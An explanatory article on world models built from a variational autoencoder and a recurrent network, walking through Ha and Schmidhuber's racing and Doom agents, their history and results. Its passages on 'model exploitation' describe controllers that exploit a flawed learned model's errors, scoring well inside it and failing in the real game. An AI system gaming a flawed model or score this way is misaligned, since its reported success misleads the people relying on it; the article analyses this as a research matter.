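# World models built from an autoencoder and a recurrent network, and the difficulty of predicting many steps ahead

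## What a learned world model is

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, given what an agent has observed so far and which action it takes. The agent is the program that chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them, such as a video game, a physics simulator or the room around a robot. A neural network learns the environment's rules, with varying accuracy, from recordings of an agent's actions and what followed them, so no programmer has to write the rules in. The agent in these recordings often acts at random.

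The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that distinguish a world model from an ordinary forecaster: its predictions depend on the action, it can run for many steps on its own output, and something else uses its predictions to make decisions. Many researchers use the term only for a function that predicts the next state of the environment, together with one that predicts the reward. Its use has broadened over time, and others apply it to general-purpose simulators. People still argue over whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify. The narrower meaning fits the agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which made the idea influential in modern deep learning.

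### A car seen from above

One example is Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, a small driving game that researchers use as a test environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a 96 by 96 pixel colour picture of the car and track from above. It responds with an action, which is three numbers for steering, gas and brake. The game then advances one frame and returns a new picture and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent loses 0.1 points for every frame and gains 1000/N points for every tile of road it visits, where N is the number of tiles on the track. An agent that covers the whole track in 732 frames therefore finishes with 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points.

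A policy, or controller, is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has received. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This is harder than learning from worked examples, because a low reward doesn't show which action would have been better or which earlier action caused it.

A single picture also doesn't show how fast the car is moving. A still image of the car halfway into a bend could show a car that is crawling or one that is about to slide onto the grass, and the right action differs between the two. (The game draws a speed indicator along the bottom of its window, so this example assumes that strip is covered.) The environment's state is the full set of facts that affect what happens next, including the car's position, its speed and the layout of the track. When the current observation does not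 reveal the whole state, the environment is partially observable. The agent can easily work out the speed from how far the car moves between two successive pictures, but it needs a memory to do so.

### Compressing the picture and remembering the past

In a racing game, an image of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours contains 27,648 numbers, most of which describe grass. An autoencoder learns a shorter description using two neural networks. The encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, z, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from z alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original image and the reconstruction. Because z is short (32 numbers in the 2018 racing agent), the encoder has to keep the information most useful for reconstructing the image, such as where the road runs and how the car sits on it.

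This training uses neither labels nor rewards, so the data is easy to collect, but the encoder gets no information about the task. Reconstruction error is summed over pixels, so a large patch of lawn can outweigh a thin detail that the driving depends on. And since z describes a single image, it doesn't include the car's speed.

The memory comes from a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next:

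h(t+1) = f(h(t), z(t), a(t)),

where a(t) is the action at time t and f is the function that the network learns. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, called this arrangement internal feedback. The network's connections form loops, so an input at one moment can change how the network processes later inputs, and this gives it the potential for short-term memory.

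If the network is trained to predict the next latent vector, it will predict better when its hidden state h includes the car's speed, so training pushes it to store the speed even though nobody instructs it to. h can therefore come to hold much of the information missing from the picture, but only experiments can show how much it holds in a given system.

### One guess or a distribution

Suppose the road runs off the top edge of the picture, then bends left on half of all tracks and right on the other half. A network learns to predict the bend as a single number, where −1 means left and +1 means right, by minimising its average squared error. If it always outputs −1, it is correct half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If it always outputs 0, it is off by 1 every time, so the average is 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0,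 which represents a straight road, even though the road bends on every track.

For any quantity, the single guess that minimises squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average cannot occur. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, described this weakness of point predictions as a fundamental problem of the early systems, whose models usually learned only such averages in noisy environments.

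The alternative is to output a probability distribution over the next latent vector, P(z(t+1) | z(t), a(t), h(t)). The training loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to what happened. If the network gives left and right equal probability, its loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every track. If it gives nearly all the probability to left, its loss is close to zero on half the tracks but very large on the rest, so equal probabilities produce a lower average loss. The two bends are the modes of the distribution, the separate outcomes around which its probability is concentrated. To continue past the bend, a program draws a sample, which selects left or right, and bases the next prediction on it.

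The track in this example is fixed once the game has generated it, but the model lacks the information to predict it with certainty. Strictly, an environment has stochastic dynamics only if the same state and action can lead to different next states, as when a game randomly determines whether a monster fires. A predictor that receives only images cannot distinguish this randomness from missing information about what lies outside the frame, so its output has to allow for a range of outcomes in both cases.

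### One step and many steps

These predictors are mostly trained to predict one step ahead. The training data are recorded sequences of alternating latent vectors and actions. At each step the network receives the true z(t) and a(t) and predicts z(t+1), and training adjusts its weights according to the error. At the next step it receives the true z(t+1), however wrong its prediction was. This procedure is called teacher forcing, a name Schmidhuber used while remarking that there was no teacher besides the environment. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained their predictor this way.

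In open-loop prediction, the model receives no new observations. It predicts z(t+1), uses that prediction as input to predict z(t+2), and so on. The number of steps it must predict is the horizon. If the first prediction places the car slightly too far left, the second starts from that wrong position and adds its own error. This is called compounding error. The network never saw such inputs in training, because teacher forcing gave it recorded inputs at every step. A model with low training error can therefore be excellent at predicting one step ahead and useless at a hundred. To stand in for the 732-frame lap in Gymnasium's example, a model trained to predict one step at a time would have to run for several hundred consecutive steps on its own output.

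A model that outputs a distribution over futures can be correct even when a sample from it doesn't match the recorded future. If a track is equally likely to bend left or right and the recorded one bends left, half of a perfect model's samples will bend right and never match the recording again. A fairer test is whether each kind of future appears about as often as it should, but this takes many samples and is harder to score.

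### A source of features or a substitute for the environment

A policy can use a world model in two quite different ways, and they make very different demands on its accuracy.

The model can supply features (useful inputs) to a policy that acts in the real environment, as it did in the 2018 racing agent. At every frame, the agent's controller received z(t), which describes the current picture, and h(t), from which the recurrent network predicts the next one. The controller did not receive the prediction itself, and Ha and Schmidhuber stress that it did not need to simulate hypothetical futures. Because a new picture arrives at each frame, errors have little chance to accumulate. Training can also give a near-zero weight to any part of h that isn't useful.

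The model can also replace the environment while the policy learns. The controller sends its action to the model, which returns a sampled next latent vector. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent dodges fireballs. Because the score there is survival time, their model had to predict both the next latent vector and whether the agent dies. This approach is attractive because a rollout, a sequence of steps played out in the model, needs no game engine and doesn't wear out a robot.

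In this second use, the search for a policy maximises an expected sum of rewards over rollouts of the model. Zidan and colleagues write it as

J(π) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(t+H−1) ],

where π is the policy, H the horizon and γ a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E runs over futures that the model generates, so the winning policy is the best one for the model. Wherever the model errs in the agent's favour, the search has a reason to go there. Model exploitation is the result: a high score in the model and failure in the real environment.

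Rawat (2026) mixes up the two uses in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, saying that the racing controller learned from rollouts of the predictor. In Ha and Schmidhuber's procedure, the candidate racing controllers drove in the actual game, and only the Doom controller learned inside the model. The racing score is therefore not evidence that the model could predict a lap.

### From 1990 to 2018

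Both uses are much older than the 2018 agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) joined two recurrent networks, a controller and a model. The model learned, by squared error and teacher forcing, to predict all of the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" units that carried the reward. The controller then learned through the model, using it to calculate how future pain would change if one of the controller's weights changed slightly. The method used the model for this because a neural network provides a formula for that change and a real environment does not.

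One version of the algorithm trained the model on random interactions, froze it, and then trained the controller. The 2018 agent follows the same order. In the other version, both networks learned at once, so the model trained mainly on situations that the controller met. Schmidhuber warned that with this approach the controller may follow a wrong model, the model may forget situations that no longer arise, and the two may get stuck, with the controller repeating one action and the model never learning what other actions would do.

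The experiments were small. In one, a controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart without any information about velocities, a problem similar to the car's hidden speed. The system never balanced the pole indefinitely. It did best when the physical equations replaced the learned model. Attempts then lasted about 25 steps on average before learning, and within a few hundred trials some lasted more than 1,000. This supports learning a controller through a model, but it is much weaker evidence for learning the model itself.

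Others had similar ideas in the same year. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) trained a world model through interaction and improved plans by gradient descent through a chain of copies of the model. In Richard Sutton's Dyna, which Rawat treats as a separate origin of the field, the agent followed each real step with K imagined steps, each starting from a situation it had already visited. With K = 50, the agent reached near-optimal behaviour in Sutton's maze in roughly three episodes, compared with about twenty-five without imagined steps. Each imagined step is a single prediction, so Dyna can speed up learning without predicting many steps ahead.

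In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) observed that earlier model-building systems ignored how reliable their models' predictions were in uncertain environments. He built one that rewarded the agent when its model's predictions became more reliable.

By 2015 Schmidhuber had described nearly all the parts of the later agent. He proposed compressing each frame with an autoencoder, training a recurrent network to predict the compressed codes instead of raw pixels, and feeding that network's internal state to a controller. In the simplest case the controller could be linear and have no memory, since the recurrent network would provide it. His report contained no experiments, and its example of a training objective was still squared error. He also warned that planning by step-by-step simulation works well only in nearly deterministic environments. He preferred a controller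 that learns to query the model, use whatever is helpful, and ignore the model when it doesn't help.

Ha and Schmidhuber built a simpler system than that. Their predictor outputs a distribution, and they trained the controller with an evolutionary method. But they kept the step-by-step simulation from 1990, which they call "rather naive", and left the querying controller to future work.

Three questions remain to be answered with evidence. The first is what the learned predictor contributes. A controller that drives better with h among its inputs may be benefiting from prediction, or only from some memory of the last few frames, which a much simpler mechanism could supply. The second is how a model should represent chance. A single guess averages the two bends into a road that does not exist, but there are many ways to write down a distribution, and the richest is not obviously the best for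 training a policy. The third is why prediction over many steps fails. The cause could be training on true inputs only, a hidden state that has lost something important, small errors that grow, or chance events that no model could predict, and each would need a different fix.

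## How the Ha and Schmidhuber model is built

The agent has three parts. The vision model (V) compresses each picture, the memory model (M) predicts the next compressed picture, and the controller (C) chooses the action. In the racing agent, V has 4,348,547 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), M has 422,368, and C has 867.

Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately made C much smaller than V and M because it has less feedback to learn from. V and M learn from reconstruction and prediction errors, and every recorded frame supplies a target. Backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. With that much feedback, it can adjust millions of parameters at once. C learns from reward, which provides only one total at the end of a game. Keeping C small makes it practical to search its parameters directly by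 trial and error.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. An agent acting at random first played 10,000 games. V (the autoencoder) learned from the images, M (the recurrent network) learned from the same games after V had compressed them, and C (the controller) was trained last. V and M each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. The parts could in principle be trained together, but Ha and Schmidhuber found separate training more practical. It also let M learn from whole games of 1,000 frames, because M didn't have to load any images. Neither V nor M was given the racing game's rewards.

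### V: from picture to latent vector

The agent shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values between 0 and 1 per pixel, which makes 12,288 numbers. The encoder then applies four convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The filters move two positions at a time, so each layer at least halves the width and height, from 64 to 31, 14, 6 and 2. The last layer has 256 filters, so it outputs 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers. The encoder uses these to compute two lists, the means μ and the standard deviations σ, each with 32 entries for racing and 64 for Doom.

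V is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which means that its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, not a single vector. The latent vector is a sample from that distribution:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I).

Here ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and N(0, I) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Because all the randomness comes from ε, backpropagation can still calculate how μ and σ affect the result. The decoder passes z through four deconvolutional layers, which enlarge it into a 64 by 64 picture.

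The training loss has two terms. With x for the pixels of the original and x̂ for those of the reconstruction, it is

L(V) = Σ (x − x̂)² + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1),

where the first sum runs over pixels and the second over latent dimensions. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In this case it compares the encoder's output with N(0, I), which serves as the prior, the distribution that the latent vectors should follow overall. The same term, averaged over dimensions, appears in Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, which describes a recurrent network that draws with pen strokes and from which the 2018 agent takes several of its methods.

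If a latent dimension has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, its KL term is zero and it contains only noise. For a picture with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is ½ (4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 3.8. Training therefore makes a dimension precise only where the precision lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL term.

If the KL term weighs too much relative to the reconstruction error, some dimensions collapse into noise. *World Models — CarRacing-v3*, an independent reproduction of the racing agent by the developer flydexo, sums the reconstruction error over pixels and puts a floor of 0.5 per dimension under the KL term, so that pushing the term below that floor doesn't reduce the loss. In that reproduction, all 32 dimensions stayed in use.

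Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the Gaussian prior. It limits how much information z can hold, and it makes the world model more robust when M produces unrealistic latent vectors. They did not test the second claim, but it is plausible. An ordinary autoencoder can leave gaps between its latent vectors where the decoder has had no training. The KL term pulls the vectors towards zero and spreads each picture's code over a region, so that the regions for similar pictures overlap. A slightly wrong prediction is then still close to the code of some real picture.

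Ha and Eck provide some evidence for this from drawings, for which they varied the weight on the KL term. For drawings of cats, cutting the weight from 1.00 to 0.25 improved the reconstruction loss from −0.98 to −1.46 (lower is better), while the KL term rose from 0.29 to 1.01. With the heavier weight, latent vectors part of the way between a cat and a pig decoded into more coherent drawings, as judged by eye. This evidence is about decoding, but no picture is decoded when C learns inside M, so any benefit there has to come from M receiving inputs that resemble its training data.

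The decoder contains most of V's parameters (3,592,803 of 4,348,547, counted layer by layer). The driving agent never uses the decoder, which serves to train the encoder and to show people what information z retains. Ha and Schmidhuber found that in Doom, V reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which is irrelevant to survival. In the racing task, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which earn the agent its reward.

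### M: a distribution over the next latent vector

M is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network that carries two lists between steps, the hidden state h and a cell vector c. At each step it receives z(t) and a(t) and computes

c(t+1) = f ⊙ c(t) + i ⊙ g

h(t+1) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t+1)).

The lists f, i and o are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. f determines how much of the old cell vector to keep, i how much of the new content g to add, and o how much of the result to output. The network computes all four lists from z(t), a(t) and h(t), each with its own set of weights. Since c changes by addition, it can hold information such as the car's speed for many steps without the network having to recompute it. The network has 256 units in the racing model and 512 in the Doom model, and h and c each have one entry per unit.

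An output layer turns h(t+1) into a mixture density, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians. Ha and Schmidhuber used five. For latent dimension i,

p(zᵢ(t+1)) = Σₖ πᵢₖ N(zᵢ(t+1); mᵢₖ, sᵢₖ²), with k from 1 to 5,

where the weights π add up to 1 and each Gaussian has its own mean m and standard deviation s. The probability of the whole vector is the product over dimensions:

P(z(t+1) | a(t), z(t), h(t)) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ(t+1)).

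A plain output layer can produce any number, including negative ones, so two conversions are necessary. Exponentials make the standard deviations positive. The weights come from a softmax, which takes unrestricted numbers called logits, exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the latent vectors in the recordings:

L(M) = − Σᵢ ln Σₖ πᵢₖ N(zᵢ(t+1); mᵢₖ, sᵢₖ²), averaged over time steps.

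Ha and Schmidhuber use a mixture of Gaussians because games contain discrete random events, such as whether a monster fires or stays put. They concede that a mixture may look excessive, since V describes each frame with only one Gaussian per dimension.

Suppose one latent number is near 0 when there is no fireball and near 1 when there is one, with a scatter of 0.1 around each value, and that a fireball appears one time in ten. The best single Gaussian has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.32. Most of its samples correspond to something between no fireball and half a fireball, and its average loss is 0.27. Two components with weights 0.9 and 0.1 put the probability where the outcomes are, for an average loss of −0.56. (The loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.)

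### What the parameter count shows about M

The published text is not quite clear on whether the 32 latent dimensions share their mixture weights. The number of parameters settles it. Each of the LSTM's four sets of weights connects 256 units to 32 latent numbers, 3 action numbers, 256 entries of the previous hidden state and one constant:

4 × 256 × (32 + 3 + 256 + 1) = 299,008.

That leaves 422,368 − 299,008 = 123,360 parameters for the output layer. Each output needs 257 parameters, one for each of the 256 hidden values and one for a constant, so there are 123,360 / 257 = 480 outputs. This equals 5 components × 3 parameters × 32 dimensions, so each dimension has its own five weights, five means and five standard deviations. If the dimensions shared one set of five weights, there would be 5 + 2 × 5 × 32 = 325 outputs and M would have 382,533 parameters.

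In Ha and Eck's drawing network, the horizontal and vertical movements of the pen share mixture weights, so both coordinates always come from the same component. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 model instead chooses a component independently for each latent dimension, which is a restriction when one event should change several dimensions together. Ha and Schmidhuber don't mention this difference, and write that their output differs from the drawing network's only in leaving out correlations.

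The Doom model works the same way but has 64 latent dimensions, so it has 960 outputs for the mixtures. It has one more output, the probability that the agent is dead in the next frame, so it models P(z(t+1), d(t+1) | a(t), z(t), h(t)), where d, for "done", marks the end of the game. The 961 outputs take 961 × 513 = 492,993 parameters. The published total is 1,678,785, and the remaining 1,185,792 match an LSTM with 66 inputs: 64 latent numbers, one for the action, and one that is presumably the previous value of d.

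When M stands in for the game, the program ends the game if the probability of death exceeds 50% and otherwise continues, rather than sampling d. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than sampling, because death is improbable at any single step. If M wrongly gave death a probability of 0.1% at every frame, sampling would kill 88% of agents within a game of 2,100 frames, however well they dodged. But the cutoff also distorts the game, because an agent can repeatedly take a 40% risk of death without ever dying from it.

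### Training M on fresh samples

Ha and Schmidhuber trained M with teacher forcing for 20 passes over the random games. They stored V's means and standard deviations for every frame and drew a new z from N(μ, σ²I) each time they assembled a batch, so the same frame gave a slightly different vector on every pass. They did this to prevent M from overfitting to one particular sample.

The noise probably also gives M a little tolerance for the imprecise inputs it receives when it runs on its own predictions. This protection is limited because M's own errors, unlike the noise, can be larger than V's uncertainty about a real picture, are not independent from one frame to the next, and need not be centered on a correct value.

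### Temperature

The temperature τ changes how random M's samples are without retraining it. Ha and Schmidhuber took the method from Ha and Eck, who divide every mixture logit by τ and multiply every variance by τ:

logit → logit / τ and s² → τ s².

At τ = 1 the samples follow the distribution that M learned. Dividing the logits by τ amounts to raising each weight to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the weights again add up to 1. For an outcome with weight 0.1 against another with weight 0.9, the new weight is 1 / (1 + 9^(1/τ)). At the five temperatures that Ha and Schmidhuber tried in Doom, the formulas give:

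| τ | Weight of the rarer outcome | Standard deviations multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.15 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |

Low temperatures make rare events much rarer. At τ = 0.1 the rarer outcome comes up about once in 3.5 billion draws, and a Doom game lasts at most 2,100 steps. If a fireball can form only through the less likely component, monsters in the model will practically never fire, which is what Ha and Schmidhuber saw at that setting. Temperatures above 1 have a milder effect. Raising τ from 1.00 to 1.15 makes the rare outcome 29% more frequent and widens every Gaussian by 7%.

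The same number, τ, controls both changes, so raising it to get more frequent fireballs also adds jitter to everything else in the scene. Ha and Eck mostly kept τ between 0 and 1, where drawings become neater. In the Doom experiments, τ was set above 1 to make the model's game harder than the real one. The cutoff for death stays at 50% whatever the temperature, so τ affects an agent's survival only through the latent vectors.

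### C: a linear controller and an evolutionary search

C multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result:

a(t) = W [z(t) h(t)] + b.

For racing, [z(t) h(t)] is a list of 32 + 256 = 288 numbers and the action has three numbers, so W has 3 × 288 = 864 entries. The three constants in b bring the total to 867 parameters. A tanh function squeezes the results into the permitted ranges, −1 to 1 for steering and 0 to 1 for gas and brake. The Doom controller has a single output and no constant, but it reads the cell vector as well as the hidden state, so it has 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 parameters. Its output lies between −1 and 1, and the program divides that range into thirds for moving left, staying and moving right.

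A linear controller can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, z and h. It cannot represent a rule such as "brake if the car is fast and a bend is close", which depends on the combination of two facts, unless z or h already contains a number for that combination. Much of the processing needed for driving must therefore happen in the networks that produce z and h, which are trained without rewards.

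To find the 867 numbers, Ha and Schmidhuber used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). The algorithm keeps a Gaussian distribution over complete sets of controller parameters, with a mean m and a covariance matrix S, which records how much each parameter varies and which ones vary together. It repeats the following cycle, called a generation:

1. Draw 64 candidate controllers from N(m, S).
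2. Let each candidate play 16 games with different random seeds, and take its average total reward as its fitness.
3. Move m towards the average of the fittest candidates.
4. Change S so that the next candidates vary more along the directions in which the successful ones differed from m, and less along the others.

The 2018 paper doesn't specify how many candidates count as fittest. When Adeel Mufti rebuilt the agent in *World Models Implementation In Chainer* (Chainer is a programming library for neural networks), he chose the best quarter, based on other experiments that Ha had described.

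The algorithm needs only a game's final score, not derivatives, and it works the same whether a good action raises that score after one step or after five hundred. Averaging over sixteen games per candidate also reduces the effect of drawing easy or hard tracks. However, the size of S grows with the square of the number of parameters. S has 376,278 distinct entries for 867 parameters, which is manageable, but it would have about 89 billion for a network the size of M. Ha and Schmidhuber describe CMA-ES as working well up to a few thousand parameters, which is the practical reason C is linear.

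One generation takes 64 × 16 = 1,024 games. The racing search ran for 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million games in the real environment, compared with the 10,000 used to train V and M. The world model therefore reduced the number of parameters the search had to optimize, but the agent still needed a large amount of real experience. In Doom, the same kind of search ran inside M, and only the 10,000 random games were real.

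### One step in the game and one in the model

With all three parts in place, a step in the real racing game goes as follows:

1. The game returns a picture, and V encodes it as z(t).
2. C computes a(t) from z(t) and h(t).
3. The game carries out a(t) and returns the next picture and a reward.
4. M takes in z(t), a(t) and h(t) and updates its memory to h(t+1).

M's output layer plays no part in this, since the agent never draws a sample from the mixture.

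The order of these operations affects what information h(t) can give C. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that C does not need the prediction of z(t+1) because h(t) already holds all the information needed to generate it. Their pseudocode does not quite support this, because the prediction also depends on a(t), which C has not yet chosen when it reads h(t). The parameter count also indicates that the output layer reads only the 256 hidden values, so the action must pass through the LSTM before the prediction is made.

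h(t) alone gives only a prediction of z(t), the frame that has just arrived. C can still use the information about earlier frames and actions that M retains to predict well, such as speed or the direction of a slide. But this information is closer to a memory shaped by prediction than to a forecast, which makes it harder to tell whether memory or forecasting helps the racing agent.

Each step inside the Doom model uses latent vectors instead of images. C computes the action a(t) from z(t), h(t) and c(t). M then updates its memory and outputs a probability of death and 64 mixtures, one for each dimension of the next latent vector. The program applies the temperature, picks one of the five components in each mixture, and draws a number from it. These 64 numbers form z(t+1), which goes into both C and M at the next step. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step, and the game ends when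 the probability of death passes 50% or after 2,100 steps. V is needed only if a person wants to watch, since its decoder can turn the latent vectors into images.

Every game in the model needs a first latent vector. Mufti's code takes this vector from the start of a real recorded game and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the starting situations were too similar without it. As far as Mufti knew, the original had no such noise.

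Ha and Schmidhuber gave M the same programming interface as the real game so that they could move a trained controller from one to the other without changing it. C's inputs have the same format in both, but they don't mean quite the same thing. In the real game, h(t) and c(t) are the agent's memory of what it has seen. Inside the model, h(t), c(t) and z(t) together make up the complete state of the simulated world, including anything that determines whether a fireball is about to form. A controller in the model can therefore access the equivalent of the game engine's internal memory, and its actions directly affect that memory.

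### Repeating the procedure

Both agents relied on data from random play. This suffices when random actions reach most of the situations that matter, as they apparently do in a room full of monsters. It doesn't when parts of the environment become visible only to an agent that already acts well. For such cases Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop, adapted from Schmidhuber's 2015 report:

1. Start M and C with random parameters.
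2. Run the agent in the real environment N times and store its actions and observations.
3. Train M on the stored data, and train C inside M.
4. Return to step 2 unless the task is solved.

In this version, M's predicted distribution covers the next reward and the agent's own next action, as well as the next observation and whether the game ends. Predicting the reward lets M replace the environment in tasks where the score is not simply survival time. Predicting the action trains M to imitate C. The idea is that once C has learned a skill such as walking, the much larger M can absorb it, leaving C's few parameters free to learn something harder, such as where to walk.

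The racing and Doom experiments each used a single pass through the loop. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, proposes repeated passes as future work. The online article applies the loop to a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, with images as observations.

Ha and Schmidhuber report that after the first pass, M predicted the upright positions badly because a randomly driven pendulum stays near the bottom. C still learned to swing the pole up inside this faulty model. Running such controllers on the actual pendulum produced recordings of the upper half, and after 20 passes M modelled the movement more accurately and C had learned a better policy. Ha and Schmidhuber illustrate this with one generated rollout from each stage but give no scores to measure the improvement.

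The loop collects useful data only if C goes to places that M can't yet predict well. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest using M's own loss as a reward during real play, so that the agent seeks out whatever M predicts badly. A known weakness of this reward is that the loss also stays high where events are unpredictable in principle, so in a random environment the agent could spend its time watching noise. Ha and Schmidhuber also suggest rewarding improvement in how well M compresses the data, which avoids this problem because M can't get better at compressing noise. This second reward is close to what Schmidhuber built in 1991, but neither the racing agent nor the Doom agent used it.

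## The original experiments in car racing and Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber tested a world model as a source of features in the racing game and as a substitute for the real game in Doom. Each result comes from one trained controller, scored over 100 games. A high score proves that the method can work, but it is weak evidence about which part of the agent is responsible. It is no evidence about how often a second training run would succeed, because the ± figures measure only how much one controller's score varies from game to game.

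### Driving with the model's features

The racing game is considered solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive games. Each game lasts at most 1,000 frames, so a car that reaches every tile within that limit loses at most 100 points for the frames it used and scores at least 900. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, generated 10,000 tracks and found an average of 289 tiles, so each missed tile lowers the score by about 3.5 points, as much as 35 frames of driving. An agent can therefore average 900 only if it covers nearly all of nearly every track. Ha writes in *world models experiments* (2018), his notes on reproducing the work, that he could consistently score above 800 by hand if he drove very carefully, but found it hard to stay above 900.

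Ha and Schmidhuber compared three controllers:

| Inputs and form of the controller | Controller parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| z only, linear | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| z only, with a hidden layer of 40 units | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| z and h, linear | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

The linear controller that received only z wobbled and missed the track on sharp corners. Its score of 632 means it covered about 73% of the tiles, if its games ran the full 1,000 frames. The second controller, whose hidden layer let it combine its inputs nonlinearly, covered about 89% by the same calculation. With h added, the driving became stable and the score passed 900.

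Adding a hidden layer to the controller, which still received one frame at a time, recovered 156 of the 274 points between 632 and 906, so the whole rise can't be credited to M's memory. The first controller did worse partly because it was linear, a limitation that h also helps to overcome. Comparing 788 with 906 is therefore fairer, but it still doesn't show whether it mattered that M had learned to predict. Ha and Schmidhuber did not try a controller that reads z from the last few frames, or an M with random weights, though others later tested an untrained predictor.

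The car-racing controller's average score was only slightly above 900. Every 25 generations, Ha and Schmidhuber tested the best controller on 1,024 games, and after 1,800 generations it averaged 900.46. The published score of 906 comes from 100 games with the same controller. Scores in those games had a spread of 21 points, which gives their average a standard error of 2.1 (the spread divided by the square root of the number of games). The 5.5-point gap between the two averages is therefore somewhat surprising, but a few bad crashes among the 1,024 games, too rare to turn up in the 100, would explain it.

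According to Ha's notes, a controller reaches a score of about 880 after 150 to 200 generations, or around three days of computing, but getting past 900, the threshold for solving the game, might take weeks. Ha considers an agent that scores 850 to 870 not much worse to watch.

Ha and Schmidhuber also list scores other people had reported for the game: 343 for a deep Q-network, 591 and 652 for two versions of A3C (both standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms), and 838 for the best entry on a public leaderboard. They did not rerun these methods or give each the same amount of training, so the list shows only that 906 was the best score they knew of in 2018. Some of the A3C agents received several recent frames at once, which gave them a kind of short memory, but they differ from the 2018 agent in so many other ways that their lower scores don't show what M contributes.

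After training the racing controller, Ha and Schmidhuber let it drive inside M, where they say it "appears to somewhat function". They give no score for this, and could not easily have calculated one because the racing M did not predict rewards. Wellmer and Kwok later added reward prediction and trained racing controllers entirely inside the model. Their controller scored 388 ± 157 in the real game. This was much better than random driving, which scored −53, but far below the average of 885 for the expert driver that their data-collection policy followed 90% of the time. A model of this kind can evidently be much more useful as a source of features than as a replacement for the racing game.

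### Learning to dodge inside the model

In the Doom scenario, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of steps the agent survives. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive games. An agent that acts at random survives for 210 steps.

From recordings of random play, M learned to simulate how the agent moved in response to its actions, how walls stopped it, how several fireballs travelled and when one hit the agent. It did not track the number of monsters correctly. Ha and Schmidhuber trained C inside this imperfect simulation with the temperature set to 1.15, which made the simulation slightly more random than the distribution M had learned. They then tested C in the real game, where it averaged 1,092 ± 556 steps over 100 games.

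The standard error of that average is 56 steps, so the average is well above 750. This is the stronger of the two demonstrations, because C had no experience of the real game during training. But the scores vary so widely that, if they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the games would have ended before step 750. Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller in the real Doom game, so nobody can tell from their results how much performance an agent loses by learning in M.

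They repeated the procedure at five temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Score inside M | Score in the real game | Inside minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | not reported | 210 ± 108 | |
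| Best public leaderboard entry | | 820 ± 58 | |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers almost always survived to the end inside M but did no better than a random policy in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber write that such a controller does even worse than a random policy, but the scores, 193 for the controller and 210 for the random policy, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

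Since the monsters inside M don't fire at τ = 0.10, any controller would score close to 2,100 there. The evolutionary search therefore had no basis for choosing between controllers, and the controller it chose plays about as well as a random one. This is a failure of the model, and C could benefit from it without a clever strategy. Ha and Schmidhuber do not describe what happened at τ = 0.50, where the monsters may have fired occasionally.

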